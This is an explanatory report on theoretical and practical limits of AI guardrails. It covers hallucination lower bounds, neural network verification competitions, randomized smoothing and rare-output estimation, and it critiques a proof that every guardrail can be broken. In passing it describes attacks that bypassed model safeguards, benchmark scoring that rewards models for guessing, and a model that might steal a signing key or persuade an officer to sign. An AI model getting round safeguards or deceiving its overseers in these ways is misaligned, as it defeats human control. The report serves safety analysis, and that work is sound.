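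Lee then asked seven of the models only to list who swapped with whom, and had a simple program apply the swaps in order. All seven models got all five logs right. For Sonnet, this cut the typical time for a 1,000-swap log from 136 seconds to 10 and the average cost from 33 cents to 15. Five logs are a small sample, since even a model that succeeds 55 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of getting all five right. The logs had a fixed format, so a few lines of text-matching code could read them without a language model.

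The remaining weakness is reading the events. When Lee trained a 4-billion-parameter model to extract updates from free-form comments in software projects, it identified the recorded value 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a method that guessed from frequencies. In another test, a small model misread one event, number 278 in a log of 43,687. The program computed every later step correctly but from the wrong starting point, so its record was wrong for the rest of the log.

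### Facts that appear only once

A model can also fail because it never received the necessary information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates, or makes plausible false statements. The limit applies after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and holds for any architecture, even if that text contains no errors.

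The proof compares writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from a list of E possible errors. We can use any language model to take this quiz by counting a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If V is the number of valid statements, then

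rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often statements above the 1/E threshold occur in the training text and how often the model produces them.

The model can answer the quiz wrongly in two ways. It may accept some of the errors. If it accepts a tenth of them, they make up more than a tenth of its output, because each has a probability above 1/E. It may also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30 percent of the training text. The model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E, so together they make up at most V/E of its output. If the model is calibrated, about 30 percent of its output must still fall below the threshold, and most of that must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula, with a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up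 only half the quiz.

This matters for facts such as birthdays. No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data concern a person whose birthday appears there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong on at least 20 percent of birthday facts after pretraining.

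We can estimate how many facts are missing from the data by counting those that appear once. If we remove a random birthday statement, there is a 20 percent chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. A new statement is almost equivalent to the removed one, so about 20 percent of new statements will concern birthdays absent from the data. A calibrated model makes such statements about as often as the training text does, and it has to guess the dates.

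The exact theorem subtracts corrections for chance, which matter for small data sets. They lower the guaranteed rate of false statements from 20 percent to about 8 percent with a million training statements and about 18 percent with 100 million, before subtracting δ. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get close to the uncorrected rate, so no proof could guarantee a much higher rate.

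According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala defined error so that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The newer theorem allows any set of statements to count as errors, so a true statement need not count as one just because it is missing from the training data.

### Why a model that can abstain escapes

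A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Neither contradicts the theorem, because neither imitates the training text. Both have a large δ, and subtracting it can reduce the theorem's lower limit on errors to zero. The theorem shows that a model cannot be calibrated to its training text and also avoid errors on facts it has never seen. Developers can give up this calibration, and the later stages of training often weaken it.

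Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, attribute the hallucinations that remain to the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer therefore scores higher on average by guessing. They propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure. This helps only as far as the model's confidence is accurate, which is why the conformal methods described earlier set their cutoffs from checked answers.

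### The argument that every model must hallucinate

Xu and colleagues conclude more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model a computer can run will give false answers to infinitely many questions. They use diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) sets out the basic construction.

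1. List all the models in some order, and list all possible questions.
2. Define the true answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 answers, the true answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on.
3. Every model is now wrong about at least one question. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model makes it wrong infinitely often.

This proof defines "truth" as whatever makes the models wrong. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, it shows that no model can be right under every possible definition of truth. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong about a particular fact, such as the boiling point of water. Abstaining doesn't avoid this result, because the proof can count "I don't know" as another wrong answer.

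An infinite number of errors can also be harmless in practice. There are infinitely many questions longer than a billion words, and a model that failed on all of these and no others would never trouble anyone. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of Xu and colleagues' theorem, but argues that such errors need not occur at a noticeable rate. The theorem gives a commander no guidance because it doesn't specify which questions a model will get wrong or how often people will ask them.

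### Which limits could support a guardrail

The limits on a single pass matter most for systems that must respond at once, such as a filter that checks every message in one pass or a model on a drone that can't wait two minutes for an answer. It makes sense to keep long chains of dependent steps out of such models and use ordinary software for tasks like recording which truck carries which crate. Theory supports this rule, but only testing can show how many steps are too many, because trained models fail well before they reach the theoretical limit.

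Once a model can write out its steps, the number of tokens it can write limits how many steps it can track. Sonnet uses about 30 tokens per swap, so it would reach a cap of 32,768 tokens after roughly 1,100 swaps. An operator could measure this rate and send logs that would exceed the cap to a program. The program removes the limit on tracking, and the guardrail should instead check that the model has read the log correctly, for example by comparing the number of events it lists with the number of lines in the log.

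Treating any of these limits as proof that a model is harmless would be risky. Merrill and Sabharwal list planning among the problems that a single pass probably can't solve in general, but anyone can remove this limit by letting the model write notes or call planning software. A safety case that relied on the limit would have to forbid those extensions and make sure nobody added them later.

Connecting the model to an up-to-date register removes the limit on unseen facts for those in the register, but not for facts that no record contains. For unseen facts, a sensible guardrail would require the model to cite a record or abstain. Developers could estimate where this matters most by counting how many facts on each subject appear only once in their training data, but outsiders usually can't make this count.

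Some limits, such as the earlier one on recognising objects under a tarpaulin, apply to the whole system, whatever tools it has. Kalai and colleagues also note that the limits of computation apply to every AI, and give decryption as an example. An engineer can use such a limit as a guardrail by building a weapon that accepts only commands with an officer's digital signature. A model without the secret key could not realistically forge a signature, even if it could run any program for millions of steps. This guardrail also depends on an unproved conjecture, though cryptographers have tried to refute it for decades. The model could still steal the key or persuade the officer to sign.

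## Can a particular trained network be proved to meet a specification?

An organisation with a trained network needs to know how that network behaves, and limits on a whole class of models rarely settle this. Neural network verification tries to prove statements about one trained network. A verifier searches a given set of inputs for a counterexample, an input that makes the network break a stated rule. If it proves that none exists, the network obeys the rule on the whole set. The proof does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds when an opponent chooses inputs from that set.

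For the vehicle classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a truck by at most 2 shades per pixel, and the rule might be that the classifier must still answer "vehicle". With 10,000 pixels and five possible values for each, the set contains 5^10,000 images, which is too many to test one by one, so the verifier has to reason about all of them together.

### Replacing numbers with ranges

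Interval propagation, the simplest way to do this, replaces every number in the network with a range. Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), nodes that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, and two hidden nodes that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is the first node minus the second. For x between 0 and 1, interval propagation works as follows.

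1. Each hidden node receives a number between 0 and 1 and passes it on, so each has a value between 0 and 1.
2. The output would be lowest with the first node at 0 and the second at 1, which gives −1. It would be highest with these values swapped, which gives 1.
3. The output therefore lies between −1 and 1.

This range is sound, meaning the true output never falls outside it, but it is very loose. The two nodes always have the same value, so the true output is x − x, or 0. Interval propagation doesn't track the connection between the nodes, so it allows for combinations that can't occur. It therefore couldn't confirm a rule that the output must not exceed 0.5, even though the network satisfies it.

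Splitting the inputs narrows the computed output range. If we treat x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 separately, each half gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, which is enough to confirm the rule. But halving the range of every pixel in a small image of 10,000 pixels would create 2^10,000 pieces. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" because their ranges are too wide, but that they work well in practice.

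### Why an exact answer can take so long

A ReLU node is active when it passes on a positive number and inactive when it outputs 0. If we knew the state of every node, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a computer could check the rule quickly. But 300 nodes have up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression

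1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if "a or b or not c" is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such expression for each condition in a puzzle, with extra nodes to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Its output equals the number of conditions only if the input satisfies all of them, so anyone who can tell whether some input reaches that output can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

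This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. A long enough search can always determine whether a ReLU network meets its specification, whereas no method can do the same for every computer program. Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, extends a standard algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily lets some nodes violate the ReLU formula and repairs them as it goes. It considers a node's two states separately only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many nodes altogether.

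### Networks that keep aircraft apart

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as turning or, when there is no conflict, staying on course. Earlier verifiers had verified only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

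For some of these networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes leave the advice unchanged. Such rules are easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities, so "far enough away" can be written as a range of distances.

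Ten of these properties became a standard test. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. The original checks took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers have now settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the prototype broke its rules in about a quarter of the cases. Each proof covers only one piece of advice at a time. The proofs don't establish that an aircraft following a series of instructions will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move.

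### What current verifiers can handle

The best verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which combines better bounds with splitting. We can follow this method on the tiny network by letting x range from −1 to 1.

1. The verifier first bounds each node with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2. Using the upper line for the first node and the lower line for the second, the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, or 0.5. Swapping the lines shows that it is at least −0.5.
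2. If that doesn't settle the question, the verifier splits on the state of one node. If the first node is active, x is at least 0, both nodes equal x, and the output is 0. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, both nodes are 0, and the output is again 0.
3. In a larger network, the verifier drops every case in which the bounds prove the rule. It keeps splitting the others until none remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

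VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six sets of cases show how much difficulty varies.

| Network's task | Parameters | Cases | Time limit per case | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
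| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| Photographs, ImageNet (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network, but some questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but attention involves more complicated operations than ReLU, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The organisers of several sets had removed the easiest cases, so these percentages don't measure the share of ordinary images that a verifier could handle. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times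 as large as the transformers in the last row.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.5 percent of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent, a verifier proved that the answer stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classified 57.2 percent correctly, and there were proofs for 35.5 percent. Across six networks of this kind, 5 percent of the checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

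### Errors in the proofs themselves

Verifiers can have bugs. The competition counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the small-transformer cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. This could be a real advance or a bug. Ladner and colleagues warn that these cases may not expose false proofs, because the organisers had removed most cases that had counterexamples.

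To catch such errors, the competition includes networks in which researchers have hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. In the longer term, the organisers want every verifier to produce a certificate that a separate program can check, which would also reduce the need to trust whoever wrote the verifier. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 cases with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

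Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer chip rounds its results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two scores are almost equal, a real network may therefore break a rule that it would obey in exact arithmetic. The organisers rerun each counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes their judgments repeatable but doesn't show how the network would behave on a drone's chip.

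### Using noise to certify larger networks

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version of its guarantee. For each image, we make many copies, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, let the network classify them all, and take the most common answer. If the network gives that answer on a noisy copy with probability at least p, which must be above one half, then no change to the original image smaller than

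R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. In a 100-by-100-pixel image, an opponent could change every pixel by 1.1 percent of the brightness range, or turn one pixel from black to white, without changing the answer.

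The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the original image, which moves when the image changes. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the majority's answer from the 1 percent that don't, and the opponent moves the cloud straight towards it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, proves that no other arrangement is worse. The boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, a distance of 1.16, and the majority's share drops to one half only when the centre reaches it.

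The argument works for a network of any size because we estimate p by testing. By the 3/n rule, if 300 noisy copies all get the answer "vehicle", then p is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence. We generate the noise ourselves, so the copies are independent draws from a known distribution, and distribution shift can't undermine this step. But a radius of 2 with the same noise would require p to be about 0.99997, and showing that would take about 95,000 copies without one disagreement. More noise would also increase the radius, but it hides detail that the network uses. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5.

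The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote. If an operator certifies the vote but then runs the network only once per image on the drone to save time, the guarantee does not cover the drone's results.

### A stable answer can be wrong

All these certificates for images concern robustness, which means that the network's answer doesn't change when the input changes slightly. Certifying that the answer is also correct requires the right label for the original image, which the CIFAR-10 photographs have. A new image in use has not yet been labelled, so a verifier can show only that the answer is stable. For new photographs, the 66 percent from the test photographs is therefore only a statistical estimate, which holds only if the new photographs resemble the test ones.

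Too much robustness can force a classifier to make a mistake. Suppose a distant truck covers four pixels, each of which differs from the sand around it by half of the brightness range. Erasing the truck changes the image by √(4 × 0.5²), or 1. A classifier that labels the original image "vehicle" with a certified radius of 1.16 must give the same answer after the truck is erased. Whoever chooses the radius has to ensure that no change within it alters the right answer, and for small or faint objects, a radius that meets this condition may be too small to stop an attacker.

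### Proofs about language models

Small changes are harder to define for text than for pixels. The sentence classifiers in the competition recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks a medical question. To build the test, researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, used a language model to convert every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The verifier checked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same answer. It proved this in 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because the boxes also contain points that match no sentence. The proofs cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the much larger model that produces the 30 numbers.

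In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a whole transformer is. They trained models with a single attention layer to pick the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, we could prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 17 million possible lists, but with ten numbers there are about 10^18 lists, too many to run. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. For example, the model might give larger numbers more attention and copy the one with the most attention to the output. We can then check how strongly each number outweighs each smaller one, and separately how reliably the model copies each number.

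*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a model's parameters and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A wrong explanation makes the bound looser but never false, so the bound also indicates how good the explanation is. Tighter bounds generally need longer proofs.

The main obstacle is the many small effects that the explanation leaves out. A proof must cover the case where they all push in the worst direction. If a hundred of them can each shift a score by 0.01, the proof must allow for a shift of 1, while random, independent effects of that size would typically add up to about 0.1. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound, and they could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work obtained non-vacuous bounds for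 small transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of hours on a clock) and related operations. These tasks are far simpler than writing text.

Other researchers prove narrower claims. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove a certain text makes a model ignore anything added after it, up to a stated length. An operator could use such a proof to show that text added after its instructions can't change the model's output, but the model would then ignore users' questions too. They tested the algorithm only on a one-layer transformer.

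The claims are weaker for larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention in BERT-tiny and GPT-2 for inputs near chosen sentences, but these statements don't establish that an answer is correct. *BlockCert* (2025) covers parts of models with up to 3 billion parameters. It replaces a model's blocks with simpler versions, measures the error in each block, and calculates how far the errors could grow. If each of 22 blocks can double an incoming error, an error in the first block could grow by a factor of 2^21, or about two million. To avoid this, the calculation relies partly on assumptions that no block enlarges errors, which the paper can't prove for real models. It also relies on errors measured on sample texts. *BlockCert* states that it gives no guarantee for all inputs.

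### Estimating very rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied such estimates for outputs that ordinary testing would almost never find. They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular token when the inputs come from a stated distribution. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

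Some of their methods search for inputs that trigger the token and then correct for how unusual those inputs are. Another method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. This assumes the two parts are independent. If they aren't, the method counts combinations that can't occur, much as interval propagation did with x − x.

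On two small transformers, the best method's average squared error, measured on the natural logarithm of the probability, was about 2.2 and 3.2, so a typical estimate was off by a factor of four to six. Guessing the same probability every time would be off by a factor of about 13. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates. An operator wouldn't know those probabilities, so the errors may be larger in practice.

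Parulekar and Liu break a rare event into more common steps. Their method starts with many samples of internal activity, keeps those closest to triggering the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one sample in ten passes each of six steps, the estimate is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates count equally, their method did better than the recombination method on one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on a two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

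An estimate that may be too low is a serious problem for a guardrail. If an operator tolerates one dangerous output in a million, an estimate of one in two million is little reassurance when estimates are often off by a factor of five. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier estimates for having no guarantee of accuracy and aims to replace them with proved bounds. Even a proved bound would depend on the chosen distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't follow it.

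### No formula for a pedestrian

Faster verifiers would not help prove a rule such as "no pedestrian is missed", because nobody has defined a pedestrian or a vehicle in terms of pixels. With such a definition, the car could detect pedestrians without the network.

One reply is to use verification where physics or engineering already supplies the rule. For example, the competition includes networks that predict flows in a power grid, where the power at each junction must balance and no line may exceed its limit. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 cases about how far the predictions can violate such rules. This works for measured quantities like loads and voltages, but camera images have no similar equations.

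For images, researchers can write a specification about the scene instead of the pixels. In another set of cases, a generator network receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the original distance. The best verifiers settled 20 of 21 cases, with networks of up to 68 million parameters.

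Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole machine, which extends this to the closed loop, where the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next camera image. The competition includes part of such a loop for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers for visual conditions. A generator produces the camera image from these inputs, and a controller network turns the image into a steering command. Several verifiers settled all 60 cases of whether the command stays within a margin of a simple formula, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. Engineers can then use the formula and its margin in place of the network when they analyse the aircraft's path.

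A proof about a single step can also cover unlimited time. If a verifier shows that, from every state in a safe region, the controller's next action leads to a state in the same region, then a vehicle that starts there never leaves. The competition tested this kind of property on 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, each including a model of how the system moves. The best verifiers proved the property for six networks and refuted it for the other six.

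For the pedestrian, the rule might be that the car never exceeds walking speed within a metre of a person, provided the person moves no faster than a stated limit. A formula in terms of positions and speeds can state this rule exactly. But the proof also needs a generator that can produce every image the real camera might record of such a scene. If the generator never produces an image of a person in a wheelchair, or of a person seen through a wet windscreen, the proof does not cover those cases.

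Engineers can compare the generator with real images, but this comparison has the same limits as testing. Even if the generator can reproduce 3,000 out of 3,000 independent real scenes, under the 3/n rule up to 0.1 percent of scenes could still fall outside the proof. A car that meets a thousand pedestrians a day might meet one every day whom the proof doesn't cover, so it would still need a safeguard, such as a monitor that can brake without relying on the network.

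## Do impossibility theorems show that guardrails must fail?

Guardrails include a monitor that brakes for pedestrians and a filter that refuses certain requests to a language model. Several recent papers argue that such guardrails logically cannot be fully reliable. The most widely reported argument comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. When NIST announced his proof in June 2026, it quoted him as saying "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". An adversarial prompt is one written to make a system break its rules. DARPA wants theory to inform guardrails, so it matters whether theory has already shown that they can't work.

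### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write another program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist.

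Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which shows that any such method would also solve Turing's problem. We can follow the proof for the property "never sends an order to fire".

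1. Take any program M and an input for which we want to know whether M stops.
2. Write a new program that first runs M on that input without sending anything, and then sends an order to fire.
3. If M never stops, the new program never reaches the order. If M stops, the new program sends it.
4. A method that could always tell whether a program sends the order would therefore tell us whether M stops, which no method can do in every case.

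*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture. To certify the program as harmless, someone would have to prove it.

Rice's theorem applies only to methods that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A method that may also answer "don't know" can be right whenever it does answer yes or no. For example, if a program contains no instruction that can send an order, reading its code is enough to show that it never will. The theorem therefore does not rule out verifying many particular programs, including complicated ones.

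Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the vehicle classifier, because the classifier performs a fixed number of operations and its camera can produce only finitely many images. A long enough search could settle any precise question about its answers, although verifying such networks is NP-complete and the search might take too long to be practical. The same is true of a language model with a limit on the length of its input and output. The theorem becomes relevant when a system can start computations of unlimited length, as an AI agent can if it writes programs and runs them without a time limit.

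### Vassilev's proof, step by step

Vassilev (2026) published *Robust AI Security and Alignment* in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a peer-reviewed journal. The preprint presents its argument as an extension of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent system of mathematical rules that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unproved. The published abstract no longer mentions Gödel, though NIST's announcement relies heavily on his work.

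The preprint uses a version of the theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns a text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. A few words of code can print "ab" a million times, but the shortest program that prints a million random letters is usually about as long as the letters themselves, because it has to contain them.

Vassilev considers the set Γ of all prompts that an organisation blocks as unacceptable under its policy. He also considers a checker, a program that examines a statement and a proposed proof and accepts the proof only if it is valid.

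1. Γ is infinite. If it had a longest prompt, we could add some harmless words to make a longer one that the policy would also block.
2. Choose a number n. For each prompt x in Γ, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. This statement is true for infinitely many prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of up to n bits and each outputs at most one prompt.
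4. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
5. The search program is short, because only n changes in it and writing down n takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program, including the checker, takes 100,000 bits and n is a million, the total is about 100,020 bits.
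6. Suppose the search succeeded. It would output a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, but the search program would have produced it with 100,020. The checker would have accepted a proof of a false statement, which it never does. The search therefore never succeeds.
7. The statement is thus true for infinitely many prompts in Γ, and the checker cannot prove it for any of them.

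This is essentially Chaitin's theorem applied to blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes from it that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts, and that these will make the system release what the policy forbids.

### From an unprovable statement to a successful attack

That conclusion doesn't follow. The checker fails to prove a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length. To refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, a filter has to recognise what the request is for. Vassilev mentions a more relevant statement, that x is a prompt that is unacceptable under the policy, but the proof uses the one about program length.

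All the prompts in the proof also belong to Γ, so the policy blocks them. The search program can't run without a way to list the members of Γ. The proof therefore assumes a method for identifying forbidden prompts, so it can't show that no such method exists.

The gap is easiest to see with a filter that blocks everything. Γ then contains every possible prompt and all seven steps of the proof still work, but no prompt gets through. The proof also applies to an ordering system that accepts only eight-digit part numbers, yet an attacker can choose from only 100 million inputs, none of which can contain a sentence, and the developers could test them all. The system's one rule blocks infinitely many prompts, so having a finite number of rules need not be a weakness. NIST's announcement treats it as one because language offers endless ways to hide an intention.

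A much simpler argument shows that filters that must also be useful do face a real limit. One of Vassilev's examples is the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". A historian, a cryptography student and a thief could all send it, and a filter that receives only the text must treat them alike. If 990 of every 1,000 people who send the request are curious and ten are thieves, the filter either refuses the 990 or helps the ten. This limit applies to every filter with the same information. A filter that also has information about who is asking may do better.

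Experience also gives good reason to distrust current filters. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This is evidence that those systems and many like them are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that every possible filter must fail.

Press and military readers have mostly accepted the proof uncritically. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports the claim as proved and cites attacks that bypassed Claude Haiku's safeguards in 72 percent of cases and GPT-4o's in 57 percent. But those attacks retrained the models, so they don't test a claim about prompts. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page also presents the result as established. There seems to be no published criticism of the proof, and so no reply from Vassilev.

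### Prompts of limited length

Real language models accept only as much text as fits in their context window. Vassilev gives a separate theorem for this situation, in which Γ is finite, and proves it in two cases.

In one case, some program of at most n bits can output each blocked prompt. The statement that a prompt needs a longer program is then false for all of these prompts, so the checker never proves it. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove, and a checker that works correctly doesn't prove false ones.

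In the other case, some blocked prompts need longer programs, and Vassilev repeats the earlier argument, which requires n to be larger than the length of the search program. With infinitely many prompts, we can always choose a larger n, but a finite window limits how large n can be. A window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, or 32 million bits if each character takes eight. Once n is slightly above 32 million, a program can contain the whole prompt and print it, which returns us to the case where the statement is false.

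The argument therefore works only for checkers that are small enough compared with the window. A finite set of prompts has only finitely many true statements of this kind, so a checker could in principle contain a table of them all and prove every one. The search program would then have to include this enormous table, so it would no longer be short, and the contradiction would disappear.

A perfect filter for a finite context window could likewise be a table that marks every possible prompt "allow" or "block". Nobody could build this table, because even 100-character prompts have 10^200 versions if each character can take 100 values, and people would disagree about many of the entries. Vassilev rightly points out that no organisation can test every prompt that fits into a modern context window. This is a strong reason to expect gaps in a filter, but it is a practical limit rather than a logical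 one.

### Compliance and complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies the same idea to a system's outputs and credits Vassilev as an inspiration. Its theorem concerns records containing an input, the system's output and a policy. For large enough n, no sound verifier can prove, for any record, that it both complies with the policy and has complexity above n.

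Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. But the proof shows only that a verifier cannot prove the combined claim that a record is compliant and exceeds that complexity, and the complexity part alone makes this claim unprovable. Suppose the policy is that a vehicle must drive below 30 kilometres per hour, and a record contains hours of random-looking sensor data followed by a speed of 20. The sensor data make the record very complex, but a verifier can confirm compliance by reading one number, and it can do the same for every other compliant record.

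The theorem holds for any verifier that never proves anything false, whose proofs a program can list, and that can express statements about compliance and complexity. Hasan separately assumes that there are enough compliant records for some to be highly complex. This is plausible, but complexity alone doesn't make compliance hard to check. To get around the theorem's limit, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which works only because compliance can still be proved in many individual cases.

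### NIST's advice on monitoring

Drawing on Vassilev's proof, NIST advises organisations to have red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and to update their guardrails whenever the teams find one. It also advises them to plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's goal is to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have.

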